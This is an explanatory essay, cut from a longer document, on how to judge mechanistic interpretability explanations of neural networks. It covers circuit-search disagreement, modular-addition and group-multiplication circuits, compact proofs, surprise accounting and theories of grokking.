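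A fixed program also turned each circuit into a short statement, of a kind that a company might file under the EU's AI Act, about which layers do the work and how widely it is spread. If we pick two of the analyses at random, their statements differ 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of analyses, was that the behavior depends on many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28%, was that it depends on a few components in late layers. Agreeing on any one choice in advance would not have helped much:

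| What all analysts agree on | Pairs of analyses with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% |
| The metric | 59% |
| The kind of ablation | 70% |
| The search method | 70% |
| The size threshold | 71% |
| The way of corrupting the prompt | 71% |
| The version of the prompts | 72% |
| The random sample of prompts | 73% |
| The size of the circuit, with statements about layers only | 27% |

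The last row is the fairest measure of disagreement about where the behavior comes from. The rate there is much lower than 73%, and also lower than the 38% that Mahale found for random circuits of matching sizes, so the search results do reflect something about the network. But one pair in four still disagrees about whether the behavior comes mainly from early, middle or late layers.

These figures give every combination of options the same weight. Real analysts tend to copy each other's settings, so two real analyses would probably agree more often than two drawn at random from the grid. The grid is better evidence of what one analyst could do with these options. Of the analyses that produced a circuit, 48% pointed to early layers and 44% to late ones. A researcher who favored either answer could have found thousands of analyses to support it, each using published settings. Mahale studied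 only one model and one task, so the numbers may be quite different for others.

### Perfect explanations of a tiny network

More data or a better metric might settle some of these disagreements. But Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that disagreement can remain even when every explanation passes perfectly. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit in it.

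Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that might carry out the steps. To test a match, they used activation patching and checked that the output changed exactly as the algorithm implied. Both algorithms passed, with a combined total of 159 perfect matches. Méloux and colleagues regard most of these explanations as incompatible, because they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

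The median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of each hidden layer increased from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less of the network unused. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to extrapolate to them from either trend.

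Success like Penny's would not help to choose among these explanations. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, and all 85 circuits give the right output for each, so Ines and Omar could have picked different circuits and both forecast every output correctly. Successful predictions are evidence against overfitting, but here there is no noise to overfit. The explanations differ only in what they imply about the inside of the network, so a forecast can distinguish them only if it concerns an intervention for which they predict different results.

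Méloux and colleagues consider whether we need a single explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. If the aim is to predict or control a network, several explanations might serve equally well. But if a reviewer wants to know whether disabling a component will remove a dangerous behavior, it matters whether the explanation includes that component.

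### Parts of one mechanism

These circuits may all be pieces of the same mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example. A network has one input, which is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behavior perfectly, and so does a circuit containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't help. But if we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the circuit containing only B would output 0. Setting B to 1 while the input is 0 would reveal the same problem with the circuit containing only A, so each circuit contains only part of the mechanism.

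Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar in real language models, using almost the same task as Ines. The prompt contains five random words, a target word and ten more random words, then repeats the first five, so the model should produce the target next. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. Three repetitions of each condition on each of five Pythia models (open models of different sizes) gave 75 circuits.

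Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits, although the circuits looked specialized. Circuits for rarer words were larger, and some connections appeared in only some bands' circuits. But connections found with only one band generally helped with the other bands too. In every model but the smallest, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search within a single band also gave different circuits.

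They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or answering from memory. The tests detected the difference in six models where ablation had already shown that the two rules used different components. The tests could still have missed very small effects, or differences within individual components.

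Mahale tested whether the circuits for the Mary-and-John task were interchangeable in the same way. Interchangeable circuits should mostly succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but this was almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their accuracies. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

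This is weak evidence about the smallest circuits, which were right on about half of the prompts and so explained little. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were right on about 95%. Two of these large circuits usually agreed because both were right, but they made errors on different prompts.

The two studies are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method and the ablation the same and changed the words, whereas Mahale also changed the method, the ablation and the metric. Circuits from one method may be interchangeable even if circuits from different methods are not. The reply therefore supports the general claim that the model copies by finding an earlier appearance, which many different circuits could implement, but not the claim that one particular set of connections does the copying and the others are irrelevant. Bayat Makou and colleagues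 suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that turn up in most runs.

### Random networks as a baseline

Since nobody can list all the choices behind an explanation, it may be easier to measure their effect. One way is to run the same procedure on a network where there is nothing to find. Neuroscientists did something like this in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses at the time appeared to show activity related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many brain regions without correcting for the number of tests.

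For a neural network, the equivalent is a copy with the same architecture and random weights. A researcher applies her method to the trained network and to many random copies, and then calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations. Probes on BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes on 100 random copies of the model. Some of the information was already in the words, and the random layers did not destroy it. Other probes did pass the test. Probes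 for parts of speech beat the baseline, though only in the middle layers, and probes for the locations of places around the world did clearly better on a small Pythia model than on its random copies by the final layers.

Sparse autoencoders face the same problem. They break a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers often use automated scores to judge how interpretable the features are. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores do not separate trained transformers from ones with random weights. One possible reason is that a random network preserves structure that was already in the text. A feature could then have an accurate label, such as "legal language", without revealing anything the network learned.

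A random baseline can account for choices that a parameter count misses, if the researcher repeats her whole search on every random copy of the network. If she tried 20 analyses on the trained network and kept the best, she has to try all 20 on each copy and keep the best there too. This is practical when the search is automated, but much harder when the researcher chose each step after looking at the result of the last, as Omar did.

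The random-network baseline has limits even when the search is automatic. A copy of GPT-2 small with random weights would almost never complete the sentence about Mary and John correctly, so there is no correct behavior for a circuit to reproduce, and the researcher has to decide what would count as an equally good explanation. The baseline also can't show which of two explanations is right when both score above it. Omar's three heads and a neuron and Ines's two heads might both score far above anything found in random networks, and the reviewer would still need an experiment in which the two explanations imply different results.

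## When a fitted explanation is strongly supported

Running a procedure on random networks shows how well it can fit them when there is nothing to find. Deborah Mayo, one of Giere's critics, applies a similar standard to tests in general. She calls a test severe to the extent that a false hypothesis would probably fail it. In her view, a hypothesis can pass a severe test even on the data used to build it, so a fitted explanation can be as well supported as one that made successful predictions.

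### Two meanings of "no matter what"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from Mayo in which someone averages the SAT scores of every student in a class and hypothesizes that the result is the class's average. By Giere's argument, the scores could not support this hypothesis, because it was certain to fit them whatever they were.

Mayo replies that "no matter what" has two meanings. It can mean that the hypothesis was bound to fit whatever the scores were, which is true here because different scores would have led to a different hypothesis. It can also mean that the hypothesis was bound to fit even if it was false. Giere needs this second meaning to conclude that the fit is worthless, but it doesn't hold here. If the calculated average is 1,120, the hypothesis "the average is 1,120" fits these scores only if it is correct.

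Mayo's other example of a legitimate fit is less clear-cut. The 1919 eclipse expeditions produced three results, one of which seemed to refute general relativity. The astronomers discarded that result after deciding that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. They based this conclusion on the evidence it was meant to explain, but Mayo argues that it passed a severe test. Hudson disputes this on historical grounds and thinks building a hypothesis to fit the evidence is at least a reason for suspicion. A researcher who drops a batch of prompts because a bug garbled them is in a similar position, except that she can usually show the garbled text to anyone who doubts her.

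Mayo does object to some fitting. She discusses a study that compared many features of infant care, such as nursing and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting and adjustment to school, and found several high correlations. With so many pairs to check, some will look significant by luck, just as Omar's false explanation would probably pass at least one of 20 tests. If someone picks out those pairs afterwards and proposes a hypothesis about each, the hypotheses will fit the data but may all be false.

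Hitchcock and Sober object that Mayo applies different definitions of severity to the class average and the survey. She accepts that the definitions differ but argues that they express one idea. We do seem able to ask in both cases how often the method would produce a false hypothesis that passes. This would never happen when averaging the class's scores, but it would often happen when hunting through the survey for correlations. A reviewer can ask the same question about Omar's search for a circuit.

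### Addition on a circle

The best-known fitted explanation in interpretability concerns the small networks, mentioned earlier, that learned modular addition with Fourier transforms. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked it out from a network that already added correctly. (Grokking is a delayed jump from memorizing examples to solving new ones.)

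With the seven numbers from 0 to 6, for example, 5 + 4 wraps around to 2. To add them by the network's method, we place the numbers evenly around a circle, about 51.4° apart. Then 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to about 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't simply add the angles. It can get the cosine of their sum from a standard identity:

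cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

In the example this is (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43), or about −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°. A similar identity gives the sine. For each possible answer, the network then subtracts that answer's angle and takes the cosine of the result. The right answer leaves an angle of zero, whose cosine is 1, the highest possible value.

The network repeats this calculation at several frequencies. At frequency 2, each step around the circle is twice as large. Adding the scores from two frequencies makes the right answer stand out more:

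| Possible answer to 5 + 4 | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied added numbers from 0 to 112. With so many numbers, any single frequency would give two wrong answers a score of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's score. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

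### What the weights had to match

The network's correct answers are a weak test of this explanation, because a network that had memorized every sum, or that carried digits as people do, would give the same answers. The evidence comes from the weights and activations, which would differ depending on the method the network used.

A Fourier transform can rewrite any list of 113 numbers as a sum of waves, so Nanda and colleagues were certain to find waves, but the transform didn't guarantee that they would find so few. The part of the network that reads in the numbers had significant components at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and later parts made significant use of only five of these. The map from the network's 512 neurons to its 113 outputs should then need just ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. An approximation using those ten directions left a remainder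 of less than 0.55% of the map's size.

The identity also requires that, for the cosine of a sum, the product of the cosines and the product of the sines have weights of equal size and opposite sign. At frequency 14, the weights were 44.6 and −43.6. For the sine, the two weights must be equal, and both were 44.1. Across all ten directions, the predicted combination accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance in what the network read from its neurons.

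The researchers had little freedom to force such a fit. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, so specifying the chosen set takes about 22 bits. They fitted one coefficient per frequency, and the formula explained 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million output scores. It is hard to think of a false account of how this network combines its inputs that would match all this evidence.

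Ablations supported the same explanation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced its error by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than random guessing. Some of these ablations may count as predictions, depending on when the researchers settled on the algorithm. A reviewer doesn't need to know when that was, because the ablations would have turned out differently if the network had memorized its sums.

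### What later work revised

The explanation has held up for the kind of network it was built for, but other networks can learn to add differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarizes work by Zhong and colleagues, who named the algorithm above the "clock" and found that some networks learn a different one, the "pizza". A network can also run several algorithms in parallel. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can change which mechanism a network learns, and simple networks without attention use far more frequencies than networks with it. That paper proposes a more abstract algorithm that would cover all these cases.

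Other researchers revised the explanation of the multiplication step. Each neuron in these networks adds up its inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative, so it has no direct way to multiply two cosines. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes a finding by Yip and colleagues that in some networks many neurons together approximate an integral that contains the needed cosine. This method leaves an unwanted factor that shrinks toward zero when the two inputs are nearly half a turn apart, so the network needs other frequencies to cover those cases.

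The same evidence can therefore test one part of an explanation severely and another part hardly at all. The facts about the weights would have been very surprising if the network didn't work with angles at a few frequencies. They would have been less surprising if the network did work with those angles but computed the products in an unexpected way.

Theorists have also proved that, in some simple networks, solutions of this kind maximize the margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. The proof gives a reason to expect training to find such a solution, so in Worrall's terms it is independent support for the core of the explanation. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric structure in an image-generating network that had learned to add numbers shown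 as pictures.

### Two accounts of the same networks

Detailed fitting worked less well on a closely related task. The network receives two reorderings of five objects and has to output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. The 120 possible reorderings form a group, which in mathematics is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Modular addition is the same kind of task with rotations instead of reorderings.

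*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the clock explanation to groups, such as the reorderings of a list. A matrix (a square grid of numbers) can represent each reordering, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one reordering after the other. On this account, the network turns its two inputs into matrices and multiplies them. For each possible answer, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that would undo that answer and adds up the diagonal. The total is highest for the right answer, because that answer's matrix exactly undoes the two combined inputs.

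The evidence was similar to that for modular addition. The account predicted the form of the output scores, and two of 120 directions explained 85% of their variance. The input weights contained almost nothing except two of the available matrix representations, called "sign" and "standard". Removing the product of the two "standard" matrices from the neurons' activations ruined performance, while removing the components that are irrelevant under the account did no harm.

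Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks with the same architecture on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons sort the reorderings into a few classes, called cosets, and treat all members of a class alike. For example, a neuron might detect whether object 1 ends up in place 5. That depends only on where the first reordering moves object 1 and which place's object the second moves to place 5. If the two places match, object 1 ends up in place 5. The neuron receives a number for each place, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the values are tuned to cancel when the places match. If they don't cancel, object 1 isn't in place 5. Twenty-five such checks, one for each combination of object and place, identify the answer.

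Stander and colleagues concluded that it is very hard to be confident in an interpretation, even in such a simple and well-understood setting. Each team had an explanation that fitted the weights in detail and had confirmed it with interventions.

### What each account left out

Wu and colleagues re-examined these networks and found that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly. Every network they trained had the features that both accounts describe. However, neither account explained how the neurons work together.

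Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had not explained why the network uses one particular set of canceling values. Many other sets would also cancel in the right cases, and some of those would nearly cancel in wrong cases too. Their account also put few constraints on the output weights and omitted a constant the network adds to each output, which turned out to be large.

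In Wu and colleagues' proposed explanation, each matrix representation has a small set of vectors, and applying a reordering only shuffles the vectors within that set. For the "standard" representation, these vectors are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for every pair of vectors in the set, and the neurons' combined output depends only on how far a possible answer is from the right one.

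Wu and colleagues found this structure step by step in trained weights, so it is a fitted explanation too, although some of the steps began as guesses. For example, they guessed one relation between the input and output weights by analogy with modular addition and then checked it. The structure also explains a result that had been puzzling. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn either of two representations of the same size arbitrarily, but the networks showed a strong tendency to learn "standard". Its smallest set has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons, while the other representation's smallest set has ten, so a complete circuit needs 100. The steps Wu and colleagues describe don't use this tendency, so it seems to be use-novel evidence, although it had been published before they started.

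They also showed that the interventions supporting the coset account were not severe tests. They repeated them on networks trained to add numbers from 0 to 52 with wraparound. Because 53 is prime, that group can't be divided into useful cosets, so the coset account must be false there. The results went the same way:

| Intervention | Accuracy on reorderings | Accuracy on addition with 53 numbers |
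|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two sets of input weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |

Stander and colleagues ran these interventions to test a circuit they had already proposed, so the results were successful predictions. They were still weak evidence, because the interventions would probably have had the same effects if the account had been false.

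### Proofs shorter than checking every case

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by a standard that doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at them. The standard comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A program uses an explanation of a network to calculate a minimum accuracy that the network is certain to reach. The program must never overstate the accuracy, even if the explanation is false. Running the network on every input would always prove its exact accuracy, so the explanation is useful only if it makes the proof shorter. A better explanation gives a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy.

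Gross and colleagues trained 151 small networks to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks have a single attention head, which attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. There are nearly 17 million possible inputs, but a proof can avoid checking most of them because, in a network like this, correct answers on certain simpler sequences guarantee correct answers on the rest. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and are based on the worst case for whatever it leaves out.

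| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs lose accuracy partly because the explanation only approximates the network. In one group of proofs, the explanation treats the head's attention as depending only on the size of each number. Proofs of the same length gave higher guarantees for networks that fit this description more closely.

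For each network in the reordering task, Wu and colleagues built an idealized version that follows their explanation exactly. They calculated the right answer's lead in the idealized version and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealized scores. On any input where the lead is larger than this possible difference, the real network must be right. The idealized version is so symmetrical that running it on one input gives its lead on all 14,400.

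They applied this to 100 networks. The coset explanation could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% for any of them. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and computing the guarantee took about a third as long as running every input. For roughly half of the networks, though, it guaranteed nothing. They had not realized until the proofs failed that many of the networks departed from the explanation, for instance because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Among the 55 networks in which they found no departure, the average guarantee was 92%.

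A high guarantee from a short proof is strong evidence for an explanation, since a false explanation would rarely simplify the calculation without lowering the guarantee. A guarantee of 0% is much weaker evidence against an explanation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A more skillful translation of the coset account into a proof might have produced a higher guarantee.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards explanations that are both accurate and simple, and cites another 2025 study that uses it. The main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. When Gross and colleagues approximated three matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. Their networks had one layer, and in a network with dozens of layers, worst-case errors could easily become too large to guarantee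 anything useful.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that a proof has to rule out every accidental interaction between parts of a network, and that proving something has no structure is very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of pi are zeros, but we expect it because we know of no pattern that would make zeros more or less common. ARC wants to explain networks in the same way, by assuming there is no further structure until someone points it out.

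Such an explanation guarantees nothing, so ARC needed another way to measure its quality. Its answer, surprise accounting, adds up two quantities in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on, and the second measures how unlikely the behavior remains if we accept the explanation. One bit is the amount of surprise in correctly calling a fair coin toss.

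ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves look random and receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as flipping 256 heads in a row. An observer can then notice three things. The final gate is an OR gate, which would output TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. The NOT gates in one half follow a regular pattern relative to those in the other. Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate.

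| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the swapped AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Together, the three observations show that one half always outputs the opposite of the other, so one of the two outputs must be TRUE. The total would still be 23 bits if someone had made these observations after learning what the circuit does. But each observation has to save at least as many bits as it takes to describe. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and at first saves barely more than that, so an observer who stopped there would have gained almost nothing.

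The same test applies to Omar's addition about commas. If it takes ten bits to state, it is worth including only if it makes the model's behavior about a thousand times as probable. This resembles the message length that Dowe and colleagues prefer, but here the explanation must cover why these particular gates produce the circuit's 256 outputs. The shortest description of those outputs, "always TRUE", does not explain that.

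The bits are easy to count in the example because each gate has only a few alternatives. For a language model, it is much less clear how many bits a label such as "legal language" needs, and two reviewers could disagree about the total. Assuming no further structure is also risky, because the estimate will be wrong if an unnoticed second component cancels out the one in the explanation.

On the network that picks the largest of four numbers, an explanation of this kind gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes the program's current goal as estimating properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as running the network on random samples would, with a certificate of that accuracy. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's research, the team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler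 networks with random weights. ARC has not given up on larger networks, and *Returning to ARC* describes its returning executive director's plan to spend six months on finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect and correct misalignment.

### Which inputs a guarantee covers

Both standards measure an explanation against a chosen set of inputs. Gross and colleagues' guarantees assume that every sequence of four numbers is equally likely. In their networks, copying a number reliably gives that number the highest score only if it is larger than about 7. This hardly matters if all sequences are equally likely, because only about 0.01% of them consist entirely of smaller numbers. But even with a guarantee of 95% overall, a user who submitted only small numbers would always be relying on a part of the network where the explanation is inaccurate.

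Such a user could ask for a new proof that covers only small numbers, since the method also works for other sets of inputs. For a language model, someone would first have to specify which prompts it will receive and define precisely what counts as a bad answer. A reviewer who is worried about prompts nobody has thought of can't write that specification.

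## Circuit explanations that forecast new behavior

To make a forecast, a researcher only has to name one new situation and say what the network will do in it. The best-known forecasts from a circuit explanation concern grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to solve new ones. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a theory of why this happens and used it to forecast two kinds of behavior that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported.

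### Two circuits competing under weight decay

Nanda and colleagues had already worked out the trigonometric algorithm that a network uses for modular addition once it has grokked. They had shown that this circuit keeps growing stronger long after the network answers every training example correctly. It was less clear why training would build this circuit when the network already had another solution that worked on those examples.

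Varma and colleagues explain this as a competition between two families of circuits. A memorizing circuit stores the answer to each training example, while a generalizing circuit computes the answer by a rule. Training favors larger logits for the right answer, because they make the network more confident, and a circuit usually needs larger weights to produce them. But most grokking experiments also use weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights toward zero. Training then minimizes

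total loss = prediction error + α × ½ × (parameter norm)²

where the parameter norm measures the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty.

A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient, the network can keep lowering its total loss by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorizing one, even when it already gets every training example right. Performance on new examples improves late because the generalizing circuit is slower to learn. In a simulation with two lookup tables in place of real circuits, these conditions were enough to produce grokking. Performance on new examples never improved when Varma and colleagues made the generalizing table less efficient, and it improved without a delay when they made both tables equally fast to learn.

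Efficiency should also depend on the size of the training set. A memorizing circuit has to store more for nearly every added example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. A generalizing circuit already gives the right answer to the added example, so it doesn't have to change. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient for very small datasets and generalizing for large ones. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size. It depends only on the circuits' relative efficiency, so changing the strength of weight decay should not move it.

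### Four predictions about dataset size

They tested four predictions, mainly on one-layer transformers that add numbers from 0 to 112 with wraparound. There are 12,769 such sums.

| Prediction | Result | What would have counted against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| As the dataset grows, a memorizing circuit needs larger weights to produce the same logits, and a generalizing circuit does not | Correct on average, with wide variation between runs | The same trend for both circuits |
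| A network that has grokked will go back to memorizing if it continues training on few enough examples, with a sharp change near the critical size | Correct, also on other tasks | Accuracy that stays high, or that declines gradually as the dataset shrinks |
| Its final accuracy will not depend on the strength of weight decay | Correct, with almost identical curves | Different curves for different strengths |
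| Near the critical size, a network may improve only to middling accuracy | Clear in at least 6 of 200 runs | Nothing |

To test the first prediction, they needed networks with only one kind of circuit. They got memorizing networks by training on random answers, so there was no rule to learn. They got generalizing networks by training on large datasets, and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric algorithm.

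The second and third predictions concern ungrokking, in which a network loses accuracy when it is trained further on fewer of the old examples. Networks were already known to lose old abilities when they train on something new, but this catastrophic forgetting gave less reason to expect a loss here, because the second stage of training contained no new examples. The theory also implied roughly how small the training set would have to be for the loss to begin. The third prediction, that more weight decay would not change the outcome, seems the most impressive of the four, because weight decay drives the whole process in this theory and it would have been natural to guess the opposite.

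The fourth prediction, semi-grokking, is much weaker. Varma and colleagues write that it is "not strictly implied" by their theory. When the two circuits are about equally efficient, training could settle on one of them or on a mixture, and the theory doesn't determine which. They searched for mixtures by training ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. Their example run reached a final accuracy of 83% on new examples. Many other networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs (passes through the training data) and then generalized fully. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalized fully with more training. If no network had semi-grokked, they could have kept the theory and concluded that training always settles on one circuit. Yet they also cite semi-grokking against a rival theory, which holds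 that a network generalizes once it has enough data to determine the right representation.

They conclude that theirs is the only explanation they know of "that has made (and confirmed) such surprising advance predictions", and that this gives them "significant confidence" in it. The ungrokking results justify much of this confidence if the predictions came before the results, but readers have to rely on the paper's own account of that order.

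### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues call the theory's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation. Other researchers had already observed grokking without weight decay, although it was slower and often much harder to produce. Varma and colleagues concluded that their explanation was incomplete but not incorrect, and speculated that training without weight decay also tends to favor generalizing circuits, but more weakly.

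Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the limitation more serious. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) report that networks without weight decay often fail to grok because of rounding errors in the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. When they replaced the softmax with a more stable function, networks grokked without weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model, in which weight decay affects the delay and the final accuracy but does not determine whether grokking occurs.

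Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, went further and claimed to refute the link between grokking and weight decay. They trained a teacher network until it grokked addition with 113 numbers. They then trained a student on 20% of the possible sums for addition with 107 numbers, using the teacher's output probabilities as well as the correct answers. The student generalized quickly, even without weight decay and while its parameter norm kept rising, whereas networks trained without the teacher failed to generalize even after 30,000 iterations.

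This is good evidence that grokking requires neither weight decay nor shrinking weights. It is weaker evidence against the critical dataset size, which Singh and colleagues put at about 25% of the sums. Their 20% is about 2,290 examples, more than Varma and colleagues used in any of their 200 semi-grokking runs. Some of those networks generalized fully, but only after millions of epochs. Singh and colleagues' networks without a teacher may simply have needed more time, though the experiments differ in other ways too.

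Another dispute is whether small weights help a network generalize or generalizing allows it to manage with smaller weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) raises this question and attributes grokking to the effective learning rate, which is the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. In its experiments, networks generalized quickly and consistently even though the researchers kept rescaling the weights to their original norm.

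Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested whether networks must reach a particular weight norm before they grok. When the networks trained freely, the norm at grokking varied by only 1–2% across different amounts of training data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) had reported a similar regularity across several kinds of network and took it as evidence for a threshold. But when Truong and colleagues held the norm fixed throughout training, the networks grokked at every value tried, from 15% below the usual norm to 15% above it. Grokking took about 19 times as long at the top of this range as at the bottom. The norm therefore affects when these networks grok, but they don't need to reach a particular norm first. The effect changed when the network had a normalization layer, as most language models do.

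These interventions are compatible with the core of Varma and colleagues' theory, because a network with a fixed norm can still produce larger logits by relying on the more efficient circuit. Newer work also supports that core. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) constructs memorizing and generalizing solutions mathematically and finds that the generalizing ones have a strictly smaller norm once the training set is large enough. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares learning rules. Some that depart from the ordinary gradient fit the training data but stayed near zero accuracy on new examples for 15,000 epochs. That pattern matches the weight-decay account, because such rules can preserve weight that doesn't affect the training answers and that weight decay would otherwise remove.

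The theory also failed to anticipate a result in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), which reports that networks trained without weight decay can grok and then, after about ten million steps, lose the ability to generalize, even though the dataset stays the same. This differs from ungrokking, which requires a smaller dataset.

These studies don't contradict the ungrokking results, but they weaken the idea that competition under weight decay explains grokking in general. The four successful forecasts could offer little support for that idea, because they concerned networks trained with weight decay. A reviewer who counted the successes without noticing this would have overestimated how widely the theory applies.

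### Confusing a model about the length of a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) made a forecast about a much larger network, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When this model continues text with a fixed line width, it has to determine when to start a new line, but the tokens it receives don't directly show how long a line is. In their explanation, the model estimates the number of characters since the last line break, compares this with the width of earlier lines, and then checks whether the next word will fit. Some of the attention heads involved attend to the previous line break, which marks where the count starts.

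In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters long and the last line has reached 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which doesn't fit, and the model gives a newline a probability of 0.79.

The researchers wanted to construct the equivalent of an optical illusion for the model. In other kinds of text, they noticed that some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@". These characters appear in git diffs, which are records of changes to computer code, where they can mark a sensible place to start counting. The researchers therefore expected "@@" to divert the heads' attention in ordinary prose too. They inserted it into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to the "@@" as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line correctly.

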